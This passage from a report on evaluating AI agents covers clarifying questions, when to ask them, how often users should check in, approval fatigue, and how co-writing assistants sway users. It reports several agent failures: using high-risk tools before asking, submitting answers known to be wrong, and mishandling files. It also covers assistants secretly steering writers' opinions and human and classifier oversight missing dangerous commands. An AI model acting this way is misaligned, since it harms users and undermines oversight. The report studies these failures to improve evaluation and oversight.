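| Parameter | A necessary value is missing or wrong | 46.3% | 68.7% |
| Expression | The wording is ambiguous | 48.7% | 66.0% |

Asking helped least when the request misstated the goal, probably because such a request can look complete, so the agent sees no reason to question it. If the analyst writes "gross" by mistake, an agent can produce a report of gross sales without running into any problems.

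In tasks that relied on outside services, letting agents ask questions lowered their success rate, by about 25 points when the request was worded ambiguously. Bao and colleagues found two main causes. After switching to conversation, some agents no longer formatted their tool calls correctly, and others gave up when a service returned an ordinary error. The problem is less with asking than with agents' inability to ask and then continue the task.

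The agents also tended to act before they asked. When a case had a false premise or a missing value and involved a high-risk tool, they used the tool before asking any effective question over 70% of the time. A question is of little use after the agent has overwritten a table, so the record should show when the agent asked as well as whether it did.

### Simulated users who always know the answer

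The simulated users in these tests are unusually helpful. For the *HIL-BENCH* tasks, a language model compares each question with the list of planted gaps and returns either the exact answer or the words "irrelevant question". It is quite accurate, but in a check against human labels it recognised only 91% of the valid questions and rejected the rest. Pu and colleagues give their simulated user the complete request and a list of what they removed from it. For MCP-Atlas, they instructed it to admit ignorance of anything outside the original request, but it still has every answer that matters.

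A real analyst may not know which database she means. She may reply "the usual one", answer only some of the questions, or take hours to respond. Bao and colleagues tested agents with five styles of user and found that they succeeded 56.6% of the time with users who avoided giving details, compared with over 67% with logical or impulsive users. In *PersonaCUABench*, where simulated users rated web tasks, Li and colleagues let the user answer from a personal profile whenever the original task didn't contain the answer. This is more realistic, but it can introduce a wish that the benchmark's grader doesn't account for.

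Ask-F1 also needs adjusting when users can't always answer. Suppose the agent asks about four of the five gaps in the analyst's request, and she can answer three of the questions. The agent asked about 80% of the gaps but closed 60%, and the difference isn't its fault. A tester should record the gaps the agent asked about separately from the gaps it closed.

To make the simulated user more realistic, the tester could collect a hundred questions from trial runs, put them to people who commission such reports, and count how many they answer correctly, answer wrongly or can't answer. The simulated user can then give wrong answers and say "I don't know" at the same rates. An agent that handles "I don't know" well might state its assumption in the report or produce the total both ways, but it would get little credit for this under any of the scores above.

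### Asking well and working well

An agent can score higher on its questions and still solve fewer tasks. In the full results of Trinh and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had a higher Ask-F1 than Claude Opus 4.7 on database tasks (59% against 51%) but solved fewer of them (27% against 39%). GPT-5.5 asked fewer irrelevant questions, but Opus 4.7 obtained more of the missing information, and these tasks require all of it. An agent can also notice a problem and not act on it. In eight of 20 failures where Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong objective on database tasks even though it could ask questions, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway.

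Newer agents have similar trouble. Li and colleagues found that only 24% of the 609 questions asked by nine recent agents were about a requirement the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question wasn't enough to restore the performance it lost when simulated users put tasks in their own words. In 59.9% of all the runs with such users that lost points, the agent had worked on what the user asked for but got it wrong, so more questions would not necessarily have helped.

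Agents sometimes ignore the answers they get. An LLM judge found that Gemini 3 Flash had failed to use the user's answer properly in 41% of its failed *LHAW* trials with questions, and GPT-5.2 in 22%. The tester can catch this by giving each answer its own item on the checklist. If the analyst tells the agent that the quarter runs from May to July, code should check the dates in the query as well as the report's title, because an agent can correct the title but still use figures for April to June.

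## When during a run a question is still worth asking

If the analyst's agent asks about fiscal quarters at step 5, her answer can shape the whole report, but by step 190 the agent has already based most of its work on a guess. Ask-F1 scores both questions the same, so a tester also needs to know when the agent asked each question and whether the answer could still help.

### What an answer is worth

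A question is worth asking when its expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks of asking. This rule comes from value-of-information theory, which Ronald Howard set out in a 1966 article, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). The value of information is the expected result with it minus the expected result without it.

Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2 (in millions of dollars, say). With no further information, its best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96, or about $280,000. Knowing its own cost in advance would add only 1/96 to the expected profit, while knowing the rival bid would add 27/96, doubling it. The rival bid's range is only twice as wide as the cost's, but knowing it is worth 27 times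 as much because the company can use it to control whether it wins the contract.

An agent's uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to what it should ask. If the company's two databases hold the same sales figures, the agent gains nothing by asking which one the analyst prefers, however unsure it is of the answer. Howard also found that knowing both the cost and the rival bid was worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, so an agent that values its questions one at a time may undervalue a set of them. These values assume a perfectly reliable answer, so they are upper limits for an analyst who may misremember.

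Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied similar reasoning to software that offers help. His system, LookOut, estimated the probability p that someone reading an email wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask, or go ahead and fill in an appointment. The expected utility of going ahead is

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

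and the other two options have formulas of the same form. Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants the appointment and 0 if not, asking is worth 0.8 and 0.6, and doing nothing is worth 0.2 and 1. LookOut should then do nothing when p is below 40%, ask when it is between 40% and 75%, and act when it is higher. If an unwanted action becomes more harmful, the upper threshold rises and the system should ask more often.

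Horvitz also studied when to offer help. Users spent more time on long messages before they wanted the calendar, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with those. Waiting did little harm because nothing happened to the calendar in the meantime. But an agent that puts off a question usually keeps working, and some of that work may depend on the answer.

Recent methods have language models estimate these values for themselves. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash assign a probability to each thing the user might want and simulate the answers to several possible questions. The agent then asks the question with the highest

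net value = expected result after the answer − expected result now − cost of the question

and stops asking when no question has a positive net value. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, also allow for users who correct the agent after it acts. When they let a simulated user do this in a question-answering test, their agent needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more. If the analyst can glance at a draft and reply "fiscal quarters, please", a guess may take her less effort than a question. But this works only while the agent can still undo the guess. As *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out, an early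 irreversible action can limit which corrections are possible later, so the downside of that action includes everything that follows from it.

Neither method covers questions asked partway through a long run. In Dong and colleagues' formulation, agents ask what they need and then commit to a final choice. In household cooking tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent asks all its questions before its first physical action. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' hidden preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask, which satisfied 44%. This worked because the missing information concerned the user's preferences, which the agent could ask about before it started cooking.

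### Work that already depends on a guess

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, add the progress of the run to the calculation. Let C(t) be the share of the work depending on a missing detail that the agent has already done by time t. The value of an answer is then at most

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

because the answer can improve only the work that remains. (The paper defines C as a share of the steps taken so far. On that definition, a single dependent step at the start would make C equal to 1 and the answer worthless, so the wider definition makes more sense.)

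Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of guessing the wrong quarter, a wrong guess costs the analyst 60 minutes, and a question costs her 5. Before any of the work depends on the guess, the answer is worth 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes. Later on, it is worth less:

with 10% committed: 18 × 0.9 = 16.2 minutes, so ask

with 80% committed: 18 × 0.2 = 3.6 minutes, so do not ask

The benefit equals the cost when the agent has committed 1 − 5/18, or about 72%, of the dependent work.

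This share can differ greatly from the share of the run that has passed. If the agent spends its first 100 steps connecting to the databases and subtracting returns from every sale on record, none of that work depends on the quarter, so asking about the quarter at step 100 is as useful as asking at step 1. If the agent instead fixes the dates at step 5 and uses them in every query, most of its work may depend on those dates by step 100.

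The model also assumes that the agent can't redo its work, which is often wrong for a report. Suppose the agent learns that it has the wrong quarter when 80% of the work is committed, and rerunning its queries would delay the analyst by 10 minutes. The question is then worth 0.3 × (60 − 10) = 15 minutes, three times the 5 minutes it takes from her. The figure of 3.6 minutes applies to work that the analyst would have to repair by hand, or to actions that nobody can reverse.

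### Supplying the answer at five points

To measure how the value of an answer changes during a run, Gulati and colleagues took 84 incomplete requests from *LHAW*: 36 from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro. They tested four models, all now out of date. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted every request, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only those from MCP-Atlas.

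Each model attempted each task three times under seven conditions, for a total of 6,048 runs. In one condition the model had the complete request, and in another it never received the missing detail. In the other five, the detail arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the run, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The models could not ask questions, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed that a detail was missing.

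The researchers set these points from B, the average number of steps the same model took with the complete request. For a fraction f of the run, the message arrived after step

max(1, ⌊B × f⌋)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. MCP-Atlas runs took only 6 to 20 steps. When B is below 20, "10%" therefore means after the first step, and in a six-step run the 10% and 30% messages arrive at the same point.

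These are the pass@3 scores on two of the benchmarks:

| Missing detail | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
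| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, leaving out the goal did little harm if the agent received it after the first step or two, but 30% of the way through the run, most of the benefit of receiving it was gone. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. Agents that learned early that this meant CSV, a plain table format, produced it from the start. When they learned this at 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five steps, and at 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

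Gulati and colleagues conclude that missing inputs can wait until about halfway through a run, but the scores support this only weakly. Their explanation, that agents can find many of these inputs by exploring, is plausible. For example, an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can look through the tables. But on MCP-Atlas, an input supplied 10% of the way through raised the score by 0.13, and one supplied at 30% or 50% raised it by only 0.03. Inputs lost about three quarters of their benefit, much the same as goals, whose gain fell from 0.38 to 0.10. On SWE-Bench Pro, goals kept more of their value than inputs did. Goals clearly mattered more than inputs on MCP-Atlas, but it is not clear that inputs keep their value for longer.

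On TheAgentCompany, agents solved at most 29% of the tasks even with complete requests, so answering an agent's question could not help much. The three models agreed closely there on which tasks went well. The paper takes this as evidence that the effect of timing depends on the task, not the model, but the models may simply have found the same tasks hard.

### Late answers compared with none

Gulati and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their abstract that putting off any kind of clarification past the middle of a run is worse than never asking. They tested eleven combinations of benchmark and missing detail, supplying the detail at either 70% or 90% of the run, and compared each with never supplying it. The late message led to a higher score in 12 of the 22 comparisons, the same score in four, and a lower one in six.

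Two of those six are the goal scores on MCP-Atlas, 0.39 and 0.40, which are effectively the same. Late inputs on MCP-Atlas did worse, at 0.25 against 0.33, but with 28 task-model pairs, that is a difference of only two or three pairs. On SWE-Bench Pro, late information of every kind was better than none, including constraints (0.68 against 0.56 at 90%). Late answers may still have helped there because code is fairly easy to revise.

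A late answer can sometimes do harm. In a budget task from TheAgentCompany, agents learned halfway through that all figures had to be in thousands. Some introduced rounding errors when they rescaled the figures they had already produced, so they scored lower than agents that never learned of the rule. The analyst's agent could make the same kind of mistake if it learned about the currency late and converted only some of the tables.

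The samples are too small for finer conclusions. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that lacked some background context scored higher (0.75) than agents with the complete request (0.67), which the researchers attribute to chance. They found a statistically significant benefit only for outcome-critical missing goals and constraints, and only up to 30% of the run. The published sample counts for SWE-Bench Pro also add up to 88, but eighteen tasks and three models make only 54 pairs.

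The most consistent pattern is that earlier answers are better. The message at 10% gave the highest score, or tied for it, in eight of the ten combinations in which any agent succeeded. Late answers also wasted more work. Before the earliest message, agents on SWE-Bench Pro had taken an average of 0.7 steps that didn't appear in runs with the complete request, compared with 10.4 before the latest message. Some of those steps were useful exploration, so these figures are upper limits on the wasted work. With the complete request, even the longest runs averaged only 121 steps, and most were far shorter, so the percentages may not apply to a run of several hours.

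### When agents chose to ask

In another 300 sessions, on seven tasks from TheAgentCompany, the agents could choose when to ask. Their instructions included a warning that important information might be missing.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run | 11% |
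| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | none | not given |

GPT-5.2 tended to ask specific questions, such as whether to use the first quarter of the fiscal or calendar year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked broader questions but succeeded more often. The models differ in too many other ways for this to show which style of question works better.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asked at the best time. They put the best time to ask about goals at roughly the first 10% of a run, based on results pooled across all three benchmarks. But on TheAgentCompany, where these sessions took place, agents scored 0.11 when given a missing goal at 10% of the run and 0.12 when never given it. So there is little evidence that asking about goals late hurt these agents' performance.

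More reasoning may make agents ask fewer questions, so it may not help them ask at better times. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications at its higher reasoning settings and seemed to use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer.

The average point of the first question also doesn't show whether an agent could have asked sooner. An agent that asks 40% of the way through a run may have just found the second database, or it may have delayed since seeing both databases at step 3. A tester should therefore record the step at which evidence of the gap first appeared, the step at which the agent asked, and how much dependent work it did in between.

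### Asking in stages

An agent can't ask every question at the start, because many gaps show only once the work has begun. When Trinh and colleagues kept Claude Opus 4.6 from exploring the database, it found far fewer of the gaps they had planted. The drop was largest for missing values and ambiguous terms, and smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the request itself.

This fits with the case for asking early, because an agent can explore without committing to much. Suppose an old board report has an even chance of showing the fiscal calendar. Asking the analyst immediately takes 5 minutes of her time. If the agent reads the old report first and asks only when it finds nothing there, the expected time lost is 2.5 minutes. If it starts building the new report while it looks, and has done 10% of the work that depends on the answer by the time it knows, the expected time lost rises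 by 0.3 × 60 × 0.1 = 1.8 minutes to 4.3.

For the sales report, the agent should first ask about contradictions in the request and anything unclear in the goal, such as how much detail the board likes. It should then look through the databases and old reports without changing anything, and send its remaining questions together, perhaps at step 15 of 200. While it waits, it can do work that doesn't depend on the answers. It can also store the dates in one place, so that if the quarter changes, it only has to rerun the queries. Horvitz similarly recommended doing less, but doing it correctly, when software can't determine what the user wants. For example, when LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week.

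New gaps will still turn up later in the run. If one is minor, the agent can state its assumption in the report. If a wrong guess would make the report useless, the agent should ask even at step 190, provided it can still rerun the work. Before an action it can't undo, such as emailing the report to the board, it should settle any serious doubt, no matter how late in the run it is.

A tester can measure how much a late answer helps by copying Gulati and colleagues' design with two changes. The answer should arrive after a set share of the work that depends on it, rather than a set share of all steps. The agent should also have enough steps left to redo that work. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether the answer came too late or the run ended too soon.

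## How often to check in: autonomy against the burden on the user

A check-in is any point where the run pauses for the user to answer, approve or review. If the analyst reviewed the work every ten steps of a 200-step run, she would probably notice the wrong quarter early, but the interruptions could take her longer than writing the report herself. If she looked only at the end, she would have the day free but might have to throw the report away.

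### What a check-in costs

The minutes she spends reading and replying are the easiest part of the burden to count. A check-in also breaks her concentration on other work, and the agent may sit idle until she answers. If she is in a two-hour meeting, a five-minute question can delay the report by two hours, unless the agent has work that doesn't depend on the answer. She may also read less carefully as the agent asks more often.

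Researchers studied how interruptions affect concentration long before people used agents. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey had 16 people edit documents, summarise video clips and search for publications. A full-screen window sometimes interrupted them with a news story that needed a title. The researchers had chosen the moments by showing recordings of the tasks to 25 people and asking where one part ended and the next began. Annoyance was 56% higher and frustration 49% higher when the window appeared in the middle of a part than between two clearly separate parts. (The paper's introduction calls the first figure a 56% reduction, but moving the window from the worse moment to the better one reduces annoyance by 36%.) Part of the effect may come from the video task, where a badly timed window hid the clip.

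Timing had no detectable effect on how long the tasks took, but other work suggests that speed is a poor measure of the harm interruptions do. *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) had 48 people answer emails as a personnel manager. In two of three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them every two minutes. Not counting time spent on the interruptions, people finished in about 20.5 minutes when interrupted and 22.8 minutes when left alone, with no more errors. They wrote slightly shorter emails when interrupted, which explains some of the difference. But interruptions raised stress from 6.9 to about 9.3 on a 20-point scale, and frustration from 4.7 to about 6.6. Questions related to the emails caused about as much stress as unrelated questions about hot dogs for the company party.

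A tester who timed only the analyst's other work might therefore conclude that check-ins were harmless, so it is worth asking her about stress too. Both experiments were short, and participants had to respond at once, whereas the analyst can usually finish what she is doing before she answers an agent's message.

### Approving the plan or approving each step

The user can review the agent's plan before work starts, or each action as it comes up. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared the two with 248 people recruited online. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now long obsolete, and handled six simulated errands. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct each action, do both, or do neither. The table shows how often the errands ended correctly, for three of them individually and for all six together.

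| Errand | Neither | Plan only | Steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges, flawed plan | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Setting and changing alarms, correct plan | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| A trip to Japan, correct plan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All six errands | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The currency plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it missed one of the exchanges unless someone edited the plan. In the Japan errand, the plan was fine, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only people who checked the steps could correct it. The alarm plan needed no changes, and people who could edit it sometimes made it worse. Across all six errands, the groups didn't differ significantly.

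So a check-in helped when it came at the stage where the agent went wrong. He et al. conclude that checking steps brought more consistent benefits than editing plans, but the evidence is weak. Checking steps significantly improved results only for the Japan trip, and that analysis left out cases where users had already damaged the plan.

Participants rarely recognised a bad plan. For the three errands with flawed plans, between 79% and 97% of those who couldn't edit the plan said they trusted it to produce the right outcome. Taking part in planning or execution didn't make people's trust more accurate, but it added to their workload and lowered their confidence. These participants earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, so people paying their own bills might check more carefully.

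People may be better at adding their preferences to a plan than at finding its mistakes. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft system that shows its plan first and then asks for approval before actions that are hard to undo. Twelve people tried it. Many edited the plans to include their own preferences, and several found this easy. They wanted to approve payments and emails, but six thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to have to approve a revised plan after requesting the revision themselves. But several wanted more clarifying questions, so their complaint was about the kind of interruption as well as the number.

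The same paper reports that the agent's success rate on 162 research questions rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when it worked with a simulated user who had extra information about each task. The agent asked this user for help in only 10% of tasks, or about 16. The gain was about 35 tasks, so at least 19 of the extra successes must have had another cause. The burden on the user was also greater than those requests for help, because the simulated user gave feedback on plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks.

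In *Collaborative Gym* (2024), 99 people worked with a GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions. Their joint results beat those of an agent working alone 86% of the time in travel planning, 74% in data analysis and 66% in writing literature reviews. The joint results include the people's own work on the task, which made up between 21% and 32% of their actions. Satisfaction was lowest for literature reviews (3.06 out of 5), where users often had to give step-by-step instructions. Working together can also use up the agent's steps. In simulated travel planning with a limit of 30 steps, the GPT-4o agent delivered a plan in 87% of tasks when working alone and 74% when working with a simulated partner.

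*Cocoa* (2024), a research assistant, lets the user run a plan one step at a time or all at once. Sixteen researchers rated it easier to steer than a chat window with the same agent (a median of 4 out of 5 against 3). Ease of use didn't differ significantly, though 16 people are too few to rule out a difference. Many ran the plan step by step to correct early errors before later steps built on them. Two preferred to run the whole plan and fix problems afterwards, so they could work in parallel with the agent. If the aim is to catch errors before later steps build on them, the analyst should pause the agent after it chooses the quarter, but not after it formats a chart.

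### An illustrative formula for the interval

Deciding how long an agent should work between check-ins is similar to deciding how often to save a calculation that may crash. Saving takes time, but a crash destroys everything since the last save. In 1974, John Young published a formula for the best interval between saves. The version below adapts it to agents and is only illustrative.

Let c be the cost of a check-in, r the number of departures per hour of the agent's work, and w the cost of each hour of misdirected work. If the user checks every T hours, a departure lasts T/2 hours on average before she finds it. The total cost per hour is then

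c/T + r × w × T/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2c / (rw))

Suppose a check-in takes the user five minutes, the agent departs from her intent once every ten hours, and she loses ten minutes for each hour of misdirected work. Then the best interval between check-ins is T = √(2 × 5 / (0.1 × 10)) = √10, or about 3.2 hours. The exact interval matters little, because checking twice or half as often increases the total time she loses by only 25%. Checking every ten minutes would take about 30 minutes of her time per hour of the agent's work, almost ten times the minimum.

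The formula assumes that every check-in catches every departure. If each check-in has a chance q of catching one, the average departure lasts T × (1/q − 1/2) hours, and the best interval becomes

T = √(c / (rw(1/q − 1/2)))

When q is one half, this gives about 1.8 hours.

Real departures are spread unevenly over a run. The agent makes many of its guesses early, when the user's answer can still shape most of the work, so the first check-in should come sooner than the formula suggests and later ones can be further apart. The formula also doesn't apply to actions that nobody can undo, such as emailing the wrong report to the board, because a check-in afterward comes too late to help.

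### Approving without reading

The formula treats q as fixed, so if the user misses more departures, it gives a shorter interval between check-ins. Checking more often is the wrong response if she misses them because she already gets too many requests. Suppose she catches 90% of departures when she checks every three hours but only 10% when she checks every half hour. An average departure would last 1.8 hours with the longer interval and 4.75 hours with the shorter one, so checking more often would more than double the misdirected work.

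Security researchers use the term approval fatigue for users checking requests less carefully as the number of requests grows. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so dangerous commands are a better test. According to the website Hyrax, human testers in Anthropic's comparison caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic classifier that screens commands in auto mode blocked 89%. The human catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

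Fatigue can't explain most of these misses, since even fresh reviewers overlooked about 83% of the dangerous commands. The approval requests may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, running a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

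*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that judging an action may require information the action doesn't contain. A query for sales from April to June looks fine unless you know to check the company's fiscal calendar. A safety classifier would pass it too, because reading the wrong months from a database is harmless. Automatic screening can therefore spare the analyst many routine approvals, but she still needs to check whether the report is the one she wanted. The software developer Simon Willison points out that screening also leaves some danger, because 11% of the dangerous commands got through.

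Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of plans and infers that they read plans carefully. Users may pay more attention to plans than to commands, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer something else or have just thought of something to add. Participants in He and colleagues' study mostly trusted flawed plans, so the rejection rate doesn't show that people would notice a flawed plan. To find out, a tester would have to plant mistakes in plans, as Anthropic did with commands in its test.

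### What users of Claude Code do

Some users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

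Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving every action and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but interrupting more often doesn't necessarily provide oversight as good as approving each action. Someone who approves each action can correct the agent at that point and has less reason to interrupt later. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Because the product then required approval by default, part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people learning to change the setting. Everyone in the comparison had joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

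Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These were its most common reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
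| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply context or corrections, but 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 14% happened because users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how often the agent departs from what the user wants.

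Among Anthropic staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Customers who build agents on Anthropic's models also seem to supervise complex work less closely than simple work. People had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

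All these figures come from one company, and the Claude Code data mostly concern software, which is unusually easy to test. They also don't show whether Claude stopped at the right moments. Since August 2026, automatic screening has been the default on most Claude Code plans, so newer rates of automatic approval will partly reflect the default and aren't directly comparable with the rise from 20% to 40%. Some people still prefer close supervision. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), a study of software practitioners, 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed changes step by step. One interviewee thought that following an agent too closely turned the user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

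### Frequency as a design choice

How often people check in depends partly on what the product lets them do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role they leave to the user. Applied to the sales report, they look like this:

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The analyst runs the work and asks the agent for help with parts of it |
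| 2 | Collaborator | They share the planning and the work, and she can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and writes, and asks for her preferences and feedback |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone but needs her approval for certain actions, such as emailing the board |
| 5 | Observer | The agent finishes the report while she only monitors it |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action, and a weaker one can work alone on a simple, well-defined task. Even a sentence in the instructions can change how often an agent asks questions, as the "busy executive" description did in the tests with incomplete requests.

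*Collaborative Gym* had twenty travel planners and twenty data analysts use the same agent under two sets of rules. In one, they had to take turns with the agent, and in the other, they could step in at any time. In both groups, 70% preferred to step in freely. Average satisfaction was also higher that way, at 3.95 against 3.55 for travel planning and 4.25 against 3.55 for data analysis, although the quality of the results hardly differed. Giving people an easy way to intervene may therefore be better than making the agent stop more often.

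A product can also use different levels for different actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. For the sales report, the agent could read the databases without asking, show the analyst its choice of quarter and its outline, then work until it had a draft. It would need her approval before sending anything.

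### Comparing schedules

To choose a schedule, a tester can give the same agent the same requests under several schedules, such as a review only at the end, a review of the plan and the draft, and a check-in every hour. Some runs should contain planted mistakes, so the tester knows what each check-in could have caught. The tester should record how many minutes the user spends, how long the agent waits for her, and how many mistakes she catches early and late in the run.

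*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) has a design worth copying. Participants decide on permissions for 18 actions, 11 that the task needs and seven that go too far. They then see the actions the agent carried out and mark each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". They also rate how much the process felt like hard work and whether they felt in control. The actions they allowed but didn't want show where approval failed.

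The tester can then weigh the user's time against the repairs it prevents. Suppose reviewing the plan and the draft takes the analyst 12 minutes per report, and three reports in ten still need an hour of repairs. With hourly check-ins added, she spends 27 minutes, and two in ten need repairs:

plan and draft: 12 + 0.3 × 60 = 30 minutes per report

plan, draft and hourly check-ins: 27 + 0.2 × 60 = 39 minutes per report

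The extra check-ins take 15 minutes per report and prevent one bad report for every ten written, so preventing each bad report takes 150 minutes. That is worthwhile only if a bad report does more harm than the loss of 150 minutes. It probably doesn't for an internal draft, but it easily could for a report that the board will act on.

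## What co-writing studies show about ownership and sameness

An analyst who seldom checks in first sees many of the agent's choices in a finished draft. Suppose she meant to organise her report by customer type, but the agent organised it by product. She reads the draft, finds it clear and says it is what she wanted. The draft may have taught her something about the sales that makes products the better choice. But she may also have adopted the agent's choice without noticing, in which case her approval doesn't show that the agent followed her original intent.

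The closest evidence comes from experiments on co-writing, in which people write with suggestions or drafts from a language model. Some test whether writers' opinions move towards the suggestions. Others measure ownership, the user's sense that the result is their own work, or homogenization, which occurs when different people's results become more alike because they use the same AI.

### Opinions that follow the suggestions

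In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested continuations of their text, with hidden instructions to favour either the view that social media is good or the view that it is bad. A separate group of 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for the side it favoured.

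Convenience explains some of this, because the effect was largest among people who finished quickly. But it persisted among those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences, and writers composed 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. The assistant also affected how people answered a survey after the task, when they no longer had its help. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each assistant moved opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

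Few people noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Only 10% of those who already agreed with it said so, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Most people didn't think it had changed or inspired their argument.

The bias in this experiment was deliberate and strong. The survey came minutes after the writing, so the shift in opinions may not have lasted. An ordinary agent has no hidden instruction to favour products over customers, but it may still tend to organise reports by product, which would push every user in the same direction. The mechanism could also differ. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people partly infer their opinions from what they have just written, and someone who hands over a whole report writes very little of it, though she may have to present it to the board and defend it.

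The most useful finding for a tester is that the assistant also affected what participants remembered believing before the task, by 14% of a standard deviation. The researchers asked about these earlier opinions only at the end, because people who have stated an opinion may feel committed to it. If the recollections moved in the same direction as the opinions, subtracting one from the other would have missed most of the change. Asking the analyst after delivery whether the report is what she *originally* wanted is therefore risky.

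### Ownership and the name on the text

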